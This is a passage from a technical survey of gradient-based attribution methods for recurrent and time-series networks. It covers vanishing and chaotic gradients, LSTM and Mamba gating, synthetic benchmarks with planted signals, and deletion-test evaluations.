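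The slope at $x_1 = 1$ is a product of factors, the first of which is $1 - h_1^2 = 0.42$. Each later step multiplies it by $3(1-h_t^2)$, which is 0.122, then 0.0335, then about 0.0306, and 0.0305 from then on. By the eleventh state the product is $1.3\times10^{-15}$. The eleventh input, which was zero and had no effect, has a slope of 0.010. A saliency map therefore ranks the only input that mattered tenth out of eleven, with a score about thirteen orders of magnitude below that of the eleventh input.

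Each step pulls nearby states together, so the network erases small disturbances. This preserves the bit, but it also makes the slope vanish, because a small change to $x_1$ is one of those disturbances. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, analysed this unit with a general weight $w$ in place of 3. For $w > 1$ there are two attractors, states to which the unit returns after a small disturbance, and the unit keeps its sign through any run of later inputs smaller in magnitude than a threshold. For $w = 3$ the threshold is 1.30 once the state has settled, and a single input of −4 flips the sign from positive to negative.

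Bengio and colleagues then proved a general version. Suppose a network stores a bit by staying near an attractor at which every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is below 1 in absolute value. Either its state lies where the network contracts small differences, and the derivative with respect to old states shrinks exponentially, or it lies where small differences grow and noise can carry it to the wrong attractor. They were worried about learning, and in their simulations training failed more often as the sequence grew longer, even when it had to tune only the first three inputs of one such unit. For attribution, the proof implies that a vanishing gradient can be a sign of secure memory.

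Pascanu and colleagues interpret a vanished product as meaning that changing the earlier state doesn't affect the later one. This is true if the change stays within one basin of attraction, the set of states that lead to the same attractor, but not if it crosses into another. In lecture slides on the 1994 paper, Grimes and Erkan make this point about training, saying that the gradient does not reflect the possibility of moving to a different basin.

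The same network has a very large gradient at the border between basins. When $x_1 = 0$, the state stays at zero, every recurrent factor is 3, and the slope after eleven steps is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. The same weights can therefore produce a vanishing or an exploding gradient, depending on the input.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros recovers the effect. The later inputs equal their baseline and score zero, so by completeness $x_1$ gets the whole change in output, 0.995 for $x_1 = 1$ and −0.995 for $x_1 = -1$. These scores come from the exact integral, but software approximates it with a sum over a few points. Almost all of the rise happens very close to the baseline, and by $x_1 = 0.025$ the slope has fallen below $10^{-8}$. With 20 evenly spaced points, the computed score is below $10^{-9}$ if they exclude the baseline and about 2,950 if they include it. An accurate sum would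 need roughly 100,000 evenly spaced points.

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* uses 20 points. Trained networks may well respond less sharply than this unit, and comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output is a quick way to check. Occlusion avoids the problem by setting $x_1$ to zero and running the network once more, which gives the difference of 0.995.

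### Chaos

A bounded state can also have gradients that grow without limit. Consider

$$s_{t+1} = 4s_t(1-s_t),$$

with the starting value $s_0$, between 0 and 1, as the input. The state never leaves that range. If one writes $s = \sin^2\theta$, each step doubles the angle $\theta$, so the slope of $s_t$ with respect to $s_0$ grows roughly as $2^t$.

Starting from 0.3, the state after ten steps is 0.043, and its slope with respect to the starting value is −455. For an increase of 0.01, that slope predicts a fall of 4.55, which is impossible for a number between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.31 actually gives 0.993, a rise of 0.95. After 50 steps the slope is typically around $10^{15}$, and it is accurate only for changes in the starting value far smaller than any instrument could measure.

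Finite effects don't help much either. Against a baseline of zero, where the state stays at zero, the effect of the input is 0.043 for a start of 0.3 and 0.993 for a start of 0.31. Both numbers are correct, but neither is a good basis for describing inputs "around 0.3".

Can trained recurrent networks behave like this? Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that whenever they are chaotic, their gradients must diverge. The proof uses the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate:

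$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\log\lVert J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\rVert.$$

This is the product from the start of this section, so results about how states separate also apply to gradients. For the map above, $\lambda_{\max} = \log 2$. The theorem covers traditional networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks, including those that receive external inputs throughout. It assumes that the network has a chaotic attractor, on which states never settle into a repeating cycle and $\lambda_{\max}$ is positive. Then, for almost every starting state that leads to the attractor, the Jacobian product between distant steps grows exponentially as the sequence length goes to infinity, and the gradients of the training loss diverge.

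If the network instead converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the product vanishes exponentially, as in the stored-bit example. In the intermediate case of quasi-periodic motion, such as a sum of oscillations whose frequencies have no common multiple, the product can grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

Extending the result from states to inputs requires one more condition. An input gradient contains the exploding product with $\partial h_t/\partial x_t$ on one side and $\partial y/\partial h_T$ on the other, so it also explodes unless one of these factors has no component in the directions in which the product grows. A bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't establish how many trained networks are chaotic. A network that has learned to sort sequences into two classes may converge to one of two states and have vanishing gradients. Gradients are more likely to explode in networks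 that imitate chaotic systems. For temperatures recorded at Jena in Germany, Mikhaeil and colleagues estimated an exponent close to 0.017 after removing trends and yearly cycles. At that rate a small difference doubles about every 41 steps, so a window of 50 steps would still give usable gradients, while one of 1,000 steps would multiply differences by some 20 million.

Pascanu and colleagues introduced the standard remedy for exploding gradients in training, which is to rescale the gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Rescaling does not improve a saliency map, because it multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

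Averaging gradients over random noise is a more serious option, but it can work poorly in chaotic systems. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied physics simulators and other systems that apply one step repeatedly. They describe gradients through chaotic systems as formally correct but possibly useless. Averaging the output over random noise gave smooth curves, but averaging the gradients was a poor way to find the slope of those curves because individual gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps. Estimating the slope from output values alone could be much less noisy.

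SmoothGrad has this weakness because it averages gradients. In the ten-step example, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 around a start of 0.3, it would need more than 600,000 noisy copies to reduce the standard error of the averaged slope to 1. Each further step quadruples that number. The alternative method multiplies each noisy copy's output by its noise, divides by the noise variance and averages the results. It needs only about 150 copies for the same standard error, however many steps there are. Metz and colleagues caution that such estimates get worse as the number of inputs rises, and a long series with many features has thousands of inputs.

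### The LSTM and its forget gate

The memory cell of an LSTM provides a route on which the factors can stay close to 1. For a single cell,

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t),$$

where $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates and $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate content. All four depend on the new input $x_t$ and on the previous output $h_{t-1}$. The old cell value reaches the new one directly, multiplied by $f_t$, and also indirectly, because $h_{t-1}$ helps to set the gates and the candidate. The rate along the indirect route is

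$$g_t = u_f f_t(1-f_t)\,c_{t-1} + u_i i_t(1-i_t)\,\tilde c_t + u_c i_t(1-\tilde c_t^{\,2}),$$

where $u_f$, $u_i$ and $u_c$ are the weights from $h_{t-1}$. The Jacobian of the full state $(c_t, h_t)$ is

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} f_t & g_t \\ r_t f_t & r_t g_t + q_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_t = o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t), \qquad q_t = u_o o_t(1-o_t)\tanh c_t.$$

The familiar short form comes from setting $g_t$ and $q_t$ to zero, that is, from ignoring everything the old output does to the gates and the candidate. The product then collapses to

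$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx r_T \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k.$$

The gradient hardly decays when forget gates are near 1, but it decays quickly when they are smaller. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares the first case with the shortcuts in a residual network, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) calculated typical gate values at the start of training. The usual initialization puts the gates around 0.73, which leaves 4% of the gradient after ten steps. An initialization designed for sequences of 784 steps puts the longest-lasting gates at about 0.9987, which leaves 97% after twenty steps. Training can move the gates away from either value.

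The approximation drops the terms in $g_t$, which are small when the forget gate is close to 0 or 1 and the input gate is nearly closed, or when the recurrent weights are weak. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby note that the output gate starts out near one half, so the terms that pass through it are unlikely to be zero. Ismail and colleagues justify dropping the terms with recurrent weights by assuming that the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1, so that these terms vanish over many steps. But each term is added to $f_t$ before the multiplication, and a small addition to every factor can change a long product a lot. With $q_t = 0$, the matrix $J_t$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $f_t + r_t g_t$. If $f_t$ is 0.95 and $r_t g_t$ is 0.04 at every step, 61% of the gradient remains after fifty steps, whereas the forget gates alone would leave 8%. If $r_t g_t$ exceeds 0.05, the gradient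 grows, so an LSTM can have exploding gradients even though no forget gate exceeds 1.

The short form in Ismail and colleagues also contains the factor $r_t$ at every step, whereas the path through the cell contains it only once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell value of 0.5, the path through the cell leaves a gradient of 0.24 after fifty steps, while including $r_t$ at every step leaves $3\times10^{-21}$. Their claim that LSTM saliency fades over time therefore rests much more on their measurements on synthetic data than on this formula.

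Unlike the stored bit, a cell with its forget gate at 1 accumulates noise along with the signal, because it adds up whatever the input gate admits. Over 100 steps, random inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2 produce a sum with a standard deviation of 2. The network has to close the input gate to keep noise out, which introduces a product of a gate and a signal.

### Gates that multiply

The simplest gate, $y = ab$, outputs 6 at $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The slope is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so gradient times input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, whereas completeness with a baseline of zeros requires a total of 6. Occlusion also gives each factor 6, since setting either one to zero makes the whole product zero. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight path from the baseline, which halves them, so each factor gets 3. For a product of three factors, the gradient times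 input total would be three times too large.

In a real network the gate and the signal usually depend on the same input, and the gate is seldom proportional to it, so the error is rarely a clean factor of two. Mamba uses the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, which multiplies the input by a gate computed from that same input ($\sigma$ is the sigmoid). At $x = 2$ the function equals 1.76 and gradient times input gives 2.18. At $x = -2$ the function equals −0.24 and gradient times input gives +0.18. The slope there is correct, because the curve is falling at that point, but the score has the wrong sign for explaining the output's change from 0 to −0.24. In an LSTM the error depends on how far open the gates are. Half-open sigmoid gates add the most error, and those close to 0 or 1 add little because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

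*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure of completeness in Mamba to three components: the SiLU functions; the selective state update, whose coefficients depend on the current input; and the gate that multiplies the update's output. In each, the gradient includes a term for the gate's response to the input as well as one for the signal. For the final gate, the paper derives an exact doubling of the total attribution when the other two components are made linear.

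Their remedy changes the backward pass but not the prediction. In SiLU, the software treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so the whole score goes to the signal. In the state update, it treats the coefficients as constants, which makes the selective model linear for that particular input. For the final gate, it treats half of the product as a constant, which halves both slopes and gives 3 and 3 in the example. Gradient times input on the modified network then produces the scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the summed scores with the output of trained language and vision models. Plain gradient times input was far off, while the modified version came close and also did best in their deletion tests. The remaining gap was due to constant terms in the layers, which belong to no input.

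For LSTMs, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The appeal of this rule is easy to see from the cell equation. With an empty cell at the start,

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Bigr)\, i_t\,\tilde c_t,$$

so if the gates count as fixed, the cell's content is a plain sum with one term per step. Early terms still shrink with the forget gates, as they should, because the cell really has discarded that content.

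The gates are not fixed, however, and sometimes they carry the information. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward in a small game from the sequence of moves. In the game, an agent picks up coins, which count only if it has already collected a money bag. The network learned to count coins in one cell and to open that cell's input gate once the agent had the bag. When all relevance went to the signal and none to the gate, the coins got scores but the money bag got zero, even though the reward would have been zero without it. Rules that gave the gate a share of the relevance did detect the bag, but a small amount of relevance stayed in the cell and never reached an input.

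Attributions that sum to the output therefore don't determine how credit should be divided among the inputs. If five coins count because of one bag, the credit can be split between the coins and the bag as 0 and 5, 2.5 and 2.5, or 5 and 0, and each split adds up to the reward. A user who wants to know whether the bag was necessary has to remove it and run the network again.

### Telling informative gradients from artefacts

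A small gradient for an early input is informative if the network has forgotten the input, but misleading if the network has stored it securely. The gradient alone doesn't distinguish these cases, since fading memory would also produce a gradient of $10^{-15}$ if the sequence were long enough. Replacing the input with a realistic alternative and rerunning the network distinguishes them. A trained LSTM may need this check for many inputs, because some of its cells can track short-term patterns and others long-term ones, and a single heat map combines both.

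A large gradient should also be tested with an input change of the size that matters to the user. If a thermometer is accurate to 0.1 degrees, the user can shift the reading by 0.1 and compare the change in output with the gradient's prediction. In the fading-memory network, the two agree at every scale. Near the border between two stored values, a huge gradient correctly indicates that a small change could flip the output, but not how far the output would move. In a chaotic network, the prediction fails at any practical scale, and the size of the gradient mostly reflects the number of steps since the input. Excess credit from gates is a separate error that can occur even when the network is stable and the gradients are moderate. Comparing the summed scores with the change in output can reveal it.

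## Controlled tests in which the important inputs are known

Unlike the small networks above, a trained network with thousands of weights is too large to work through by hand, so researchers test attributions on data in which they choose the important inputs themselves. They generate series of noise, add a signal to some chosen inputs and let only that signal determine the label. Then they train a network, compute an attribution for each test series and check whether the high scores fall on the chosen inputs.

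The weakness of this design is that a network need not use every informative input. Suppose each one is a noisy reading with standard deviation 1, raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. The sum of nine such readings separates the classes with 99.9% accuracy. If the signal covers 900 inputs, a network could therefore ignore 891 of them, and a faithful attribution would highlight only one informative input in a hundred. High scores on pure noise are better evidence of a fault than low scores on informative inputs, although the gradient may still correctly measure the effect of a small change to a noise input.

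### A box of signal in noise

Ismail and colleagues used this design in their 2019 study. Each series had 100 features and 100 time steps of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. They chose a rectangular box, meaning a block of features over a run of time steps, and added 1 to every value in it for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. To compare a saliency map $R$ with the series $x$, they computed the overlap

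$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}.$$

This formula compares the map with the raw series, including its noise, not with the box itself. If the box covers an eighth of the inputs, a perfect map, with 1 inside the box and 0 outside, scores only about 0.11, so values near 0.1 are good.

| Network | Early box: overlap, accuracy | Middle box: overlap, accuracy | Late box: overlap, accuracy |
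|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000, 53.4% | 0.000, 98.6% | 0.019, 100% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000, 50.7% | 0.000, 53.2% | 0.013, 100% |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048, 100% | 0.048, 100% | 0.045, 100% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103, 100% | 0.124, 100% | 0.110, 100% |

The accuracies matter as much as the overlaps. On the early box, the LSTM was barely better than chance, so it had learned almost nothing about the box, and a blank map there proves little. The middle box is more informative because the network was right 98.6% of the time, yet the overlap was still 0.000. Nothing outside the box distinguishes the classes, so the network must have carried information from the box across the 30 steps of noise that follow.

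The formula includes no rescaling, so a map with the right pattern but very small values would also score near zero. But the sample map that Ismail and colleagues show for the middle box has visible scores only in the last few steps, where there was no signal. Similarly, the network retained the stored bit while the slope for it vanished.

The bidirectional LSTM did no better than chance on the early box, which is surprising because it also processes the series backwards and should detect an early box as easily as a late one. This could happen if the classifier took both outputs at the last time step, where the backward LSTM has processed only one input. If so, its blank maps, too, reflect a failure to learn.

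Fading gradients can't explain every low score. Ismail and colleagues also tried max pooling, in which the classifier receives each hidden unit's largest value across all steps. This network classified all three datasets with at least 99.9% accuracy, but its overlap scores were 0.002 or less. The gradient has a short path back to each unit's peak, so an early box should be visible. Perhaps the network relied on a few inputs near those peaks. A nearly empty map would then be correct, but the overlap score can't show whether this is the case.

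### Input-cell attention

The remedy that Ismail and colleagues proposed changes the network. In an ordinary LSTM, the cell at step $t$ receives only the current input $x_t$. With input-cell attention it receives a weighted summary of all inputs so far. If $X_t$ is the matrix with one row for each of those inputs, the network computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\bigr), \qquad M_t = A_tX_t,$$

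where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. Each row of $A_t$ holds one weight per time step, and the weights in a row add up to 1. The experiments averaged the rows of $M_t$ into a single vector and fed that to the cell. The last cell therefore has a direct connection to the first input, and the gradient no longer has to pass through every state in between. When Ismail and colleagues gave only the last ten steps this attention, the saliency lasted longer but still faded.

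The overlap of 0.103 to 0.124 is close to what a perfect map would get, but it comes from the network with input-cell attention, which is a different model from the LSTM. The gain is also not robust. When the box moved from sample to sample, the network with input-cell attention reached only 77.6% accuracy, against 100% for ordinary self-attention over the hidden states. Combining the two kinds of attention kept accuracy at 99.9% or more on the middle and late boxes but cut the overlap to 0.014.

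Ismail and colleagues used the brain scans as a partial check on real data. Networks trained only on scans from rest periods could not identify which task a person had been doing, so those scans held no usable information. The researchers then trained networks on scans of the task followed by rest. More than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that ranked highest in the attention network's map lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was evidently using inputs that ranked low in its own gradient-based map.

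### Seventy datasets

A year later, in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) expanded the design to 70 datasets of 50 features by 50 steps, combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background noise. In some datasets, the box moved between samples. In others, the signal occupied less than 5% of the inputs, or its position determined the class instead of its value. They trained LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, Transformers, and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which slide learned filters along the time axis and keep no hidden state. They applied ten attribution methods to each network, six of them gradient-based, and used random scores as a control. The main results include only networks with more than 95% accuracy, which removes the problem of the early box.

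Because a network might not need every informative input, Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scored inputs in stages with noise from the process that had generated the series, and recorded how far accuracy fell. The replacements came from the right distribution, so strange-looking inputs could not explain a fall in accuracy. At each stage they also computed precision, the share of the selected inputs' total score that belonged to informative inputs, and recall, the share of the informative inputs' total score that belonged to selected inputs. This recall is lenient, because a map can reach 100% even if it gives only one informative input a positive score and all the others zero.

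For the LSTM, removing the inputs that any method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as fast as removing inputs at random. The kind of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did, and Ismail and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. In most cases the methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not guarantee a correct map.

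Many of the maps highlighted the right time steps but the wrong features. If one feature at a given step had a high score, almost all the other features at that step did too. The maps were much cleaner when the researchers trained an ordinary image network on the same data, treating each series as an image, or when they joined all the values into one long series with a single feature. They concluded that the maps fail when time and features are separate dimensions of the input, but left the mechanism as an open question.

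The chain rule suggests a partial answer. For a single traditional unit, $h_t = \tanh(w\cdot x_t + u\,h_{t-1})$, the gradient with respect to $x_t$ is the weight vector $w$ multiplied by one number $s_t$, so the map has the form $|s_t|\,|w_i|$. The ranking of features is the same at every step, and only the brightness changes. If a feature matters at step 10 and is noise at step 40, this map can't show the difference. A larger network mixes many such patterns, and its gates vary them, but it still applies the same input weights at every step, as does a TCN.

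### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps located time steps better than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the two separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, can use any attribution method $R$ as its base:

1. Compute the map $R(X)$ for the full series.
2. Set all features at step $t$ to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes in all its entries. This sum is the time score of step $t$.
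3. If the time score exceeds a threshold, restore the step, set one of its features at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives each feature a score at that step.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

Rescaling the plain gradient of a TCN raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle-box data and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving box. Both results are still far below a perfect score of 1. Rescaling also improved the sample maps for other networks, except when it was applied to SmoothGrad.

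The method measures how much the map changes when a step is blanked out, not how much the output changes. In a linear model the gradient doesn't depend on the input values, so blanking out a step leaves the gradient map unchanged. Rescaled gradients are then zero for every input, including those that determine the output. Rescaling gradient times input would avoid this.

The other drawback is computation. With 50 steps and 50 features, the method needs about 300 extra maps if a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. A variant that needs only 100 blanks out each feature over the whole series. It multiplies one time profile by one feature profile, so it can't represent features that matter at different times. If feature 1 matters only at step 1 and feature 2 only at step 2, with equal strength, all four combinations of these steps and features get the same score.

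### Addition and subtraction

The box tests make gradients for LSTMs look close to useless, but Arras and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result with a different task. They gave an LSTM a sequence of number pairs. In two randomly placed pairs, the first entry was a random number and the second was zero. In all the others, the first entry was zero and the second was a random distractor. The network had to add the two numbers that appeared as first entries, or subtract the later from the earlier. One memory cell is enough for this, so each network had only 17 parameters. They trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14, where all were almost exact.

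Here each step has a correct attribution value. The two relevant steps should receive $n_a$ and $n_b$ for a sum, or $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for a difference, and every other step should receive zero. The table gives, in per cent, the average correlation of each method's scores with the two numbers and the share of the total score that fell on the two relevant steps. For subtraction, the correlation with the second number should be −100.

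| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: share | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.960 | 99.68 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.990 | 99.82 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.92 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
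| LRP, half to the gate | 29.035 | 54.09 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |

Gradient times input does well because the task is linear, and in a linear model it gives each input's exact contribution. To be this accurate, the network must behave almost linearly, so it can't saturate over the range of the data. The sequences are also short, and the network has to keep the first number's exact value instead of just a sign, so a small change in that number must still reach the output. The conditions that make a gradient differ from the effect of a finite change are therefore absent. Arras and colleagues left the plain gradient out of the table because it performed very poorly. A correct gradient should perform poorly on this test, because it is constant and so can't correlate with the numbers.

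Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the network to track which number came first. Arras and colleagues think occlusion fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and responds erratically when one is missing. Zeroing a step also creates a pair of zeros, which never occurs in the training data, even at irrelevant steps. This may be why three quarters of occlusion's score went to steps that should have had none. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because its linear approximation handles saturated gates badly. The LRP variant that sends half the relevance to the gate fails on both tasks because the gate controls the flow and doesn't carry the number.

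They regard the task as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails on a one-cell LSTM is a poor choice for a larger one, but one that passes may still fail on a complex nonlinear task. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues add that the LRP variant that passed does worse when the network has more memory cells, possibly because the network then uses its gates to store the numbers.

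### Networks built by hand

In all these tests, a trained network might use the data in an unexpected way. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights by hand, so there was no doubt about how each network worked.

One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains an a with a b somewhere after it, or one of three other such pairs. Hao built two LSTMs that solve it perfectly. One counts letters and completed pairs in its memory cells. The other simulates a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, and overwrites its memory at every step with a code for the current state. Hao then deleted the letter that an attribution method scored highest, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair was left, so a better method needs fewer deletions. The lowest possible result was 42.7% of the letters, while random deletion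 removed 96.1%.

For the counting network, integrated gradients needed 47.5%, gradient times input 65.7% and saliency 97.8%. For the automaton, all three needed about 95%, no better than random, and saliency and gradient times input gave a score only to the last letter. Occlusion did best on the automaton, with 52.6%. Hao's version of saliency adds up the signed derivatives for all four possible letters at each position, so positive and negative values can cancel, which explains some of its poor results. The two networks give the same answer for every string, so testing only their predictions cannot show whether gradients will be informative.

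A third LSTM predicts the next closing bracket in a sequence by keeping a stack of the open ones. Its predictions are always correct, but every gradient method gave every bracket a score of zero because the units that write to the stack are heavily saturated. Saturation alone would not make exact integrated gradients zero, so the software most likely used too few points on the integration path, as in the stored-bit example.

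### Scoring when the prediction changed

The tests so far concern one prediction at the end of a series. Hospital monitors update their predictions every hour, and a doctor may want to know which reading caused the latest change. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for this. It measures how far one new reading, $x_{i,t}$, accounts for the shift in the predicted distribution since the previous step:

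$$I(x_{i,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{i,t})\bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the whole shift in the prediction, and the second is the part left unexplained when only the reading $x_{i,t}$ is available from the new step. For the second term, a separate generative network samples plausible values for the other readings, and FIT averages the model's predictions over them. Suppose the predicted risk was 0.2 an hour ago and is 0.8 now, and would be 0.7 if only the new heart rate were available. The shift is 0.83 and the unexplained part is 0.03, so the heart rate scores 0.81.

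Tonekaboni and colleagues first tested FIT on time series with three features, in which the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of them. They ranked all the readings by attribution score and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. FIT reached 0.87, integrated gradients 0.67 and DeepLIFT 0.52. Two forms of occlusion that replace values with random ones scored higher than FIT, at 0.89 and 0.93. The gradient methods gave high scores to the first spike but also to later spikes in the same feature, which came too late to affect the label.

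Integrated gradients scored 0.93 on the same data by another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an important reading ranks above an unimportant one. This measure makes methods look better than they are when important readings are rare. If a series has 240 readings and the only important one ranks tenth, the area under the ROC curve is 0.96, while the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.1. For this reason, *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), the WinIT paper, rejects the ROC measure for such data.

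The second simulation, called State, switches between two hidden states. The label at each step depends on the current value of one feature, and the state determines which feature that is. FIT scored 0.171 on the precision-recall measure, integrated gradients 0.041 and DeepLIFT 0.038. A harder version gave similar gaps. But the answer key marked a reading as important only at the moment the state changed. The gradient methods picked the right feature and kept scoring it as important for as long as the state lasted, which counted as an error. Since the label depends on that feature at every step, one could equally call the gradient methods right. FIT has an advantage because the answer key matches its definition of importance as a shift in the prediction.

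FIT also depends on its generative network. When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced its samples with each feature's previous value, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.72 to 0.53, close to chance. FIT scores a reading only for the prediction made at the same step, so it misses effects that appear later.

The clinical data came from intensive care records, which don't show which inputs were truly important. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore removed the 50 highest-scored readings for each patient, filled the gaps with the previous values and measured how much worse the predictions became. For a GRU that predicts death within 48 hours, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.133 with FIT, 0.067 with DeepLIFT and 0.056 with integrated gradients. This test used only patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, the cases FIT is built for. FIT's clear lead in the simulation didn't carry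 over to an LSTM that predicts treatments such as ventilation. The drops there were 0.068 with integrated gradients, 0.066 with DeepLIFT and 0.050 with FIT, with error margins large enough to cover most of the difference.

### Later tests

Later papers kept using this kind of data to compare methods. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) trained a GRU on series that switch between two hidden states, closely following a test from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), which introduced Dynamask. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) reused the State data and its harder version. The 2023 and 2024 papers each favoured their own new method. Such rankings call for some caution, because the people who design the test usually developed one of the methods being compared.

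Researchers still rely on planted signals. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses them to check its method without deleting any inputs. Its artificial series also contain a repeating daily cycle that helps with forecasting, but the paper doesn't count the cycle among the important inputs because the model handles it separately. Until recently, each group wrote its own data generator. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package that plants the signals, records their positions and computes the usual scores, which should make results easier to compare.

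The most awkward finding for this approach is that its results can contradict those of deletion tests. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on the same attribution maps. They planted a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend in noise, and made it stronger or longer in one class than in the other. The networks were convolutional, and the attribution methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. The maps matched the planted positions better for the class with the stronger or longer signal in seven of eight datasets. In the deletion test, replacing the highest-scored values harmed the prediction more for the other class in six of eight. Within each class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

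Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely on only part of the planted signal. For a level shift, the attributions seemed to concentrate on the points where the level changes, while the answer key covers the whole raised stretch. A network can recognise the shift from those points alone, so a map that marks only them may be faithful and still get a low score.

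## Deletion tests on trained models, where the true answer is unknown

With real data, nobody knows in advance which of a patient's readings a network used to predict death, so researchers test the attributions by experiment. They rank the inputs by attribution score, replace the highest-ranked ones with uninformative values, run the network again and measure how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change more than when they replace inputs at random.

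The test has several versions. Comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted probability after removing the high-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the fall after removing the low-ranked ones, so a good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Another version deletes inputs in batches, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measures the area between the two resulting curves. Insertion tests start from a blank input and restore the high-ranked values first. All these tests measure the effects of finite changes, so a gradient can give the exact slope and still score badly.

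### Unfamiliar inputs

A series with a tenth of its values set to zero may resemble nothing in the training data, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it treats ordinary series. The choice of replacement therefore matters. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared several replacements across four datasets and five attribution methods. The same replacement could disturb predictions of one class far more than another, and the replacements that worked best on average often had the widest gap between classes. For example, if a network labels a flat series "healthy", zeros will only overturn its diagnoses of illness.

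*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within some tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. A network trained only on complete records fails the second condition, however good its attributions are. One could retrain it on records with random gaps, but the test would then evaluate the retrained network, not the original.

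### Contributions that cancel

The other problem arises even if the network handles gaps perfectly. Suppose a model adds up four contributions of 4, −4, 1 and 1. If we delete the top two together under a perfect ranking by size, the output doesn't change, because they cancel. If we use a poor ranking that puts the two small contributions first, the output changes by 2, so the poor ranking scores better on the test.

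Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argue that this flaw has biased research on time series towards methods whose top scores all push the same way. Their replacement, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the values one at a time and adds up the size of every move:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\bigr\rVert_1.$$

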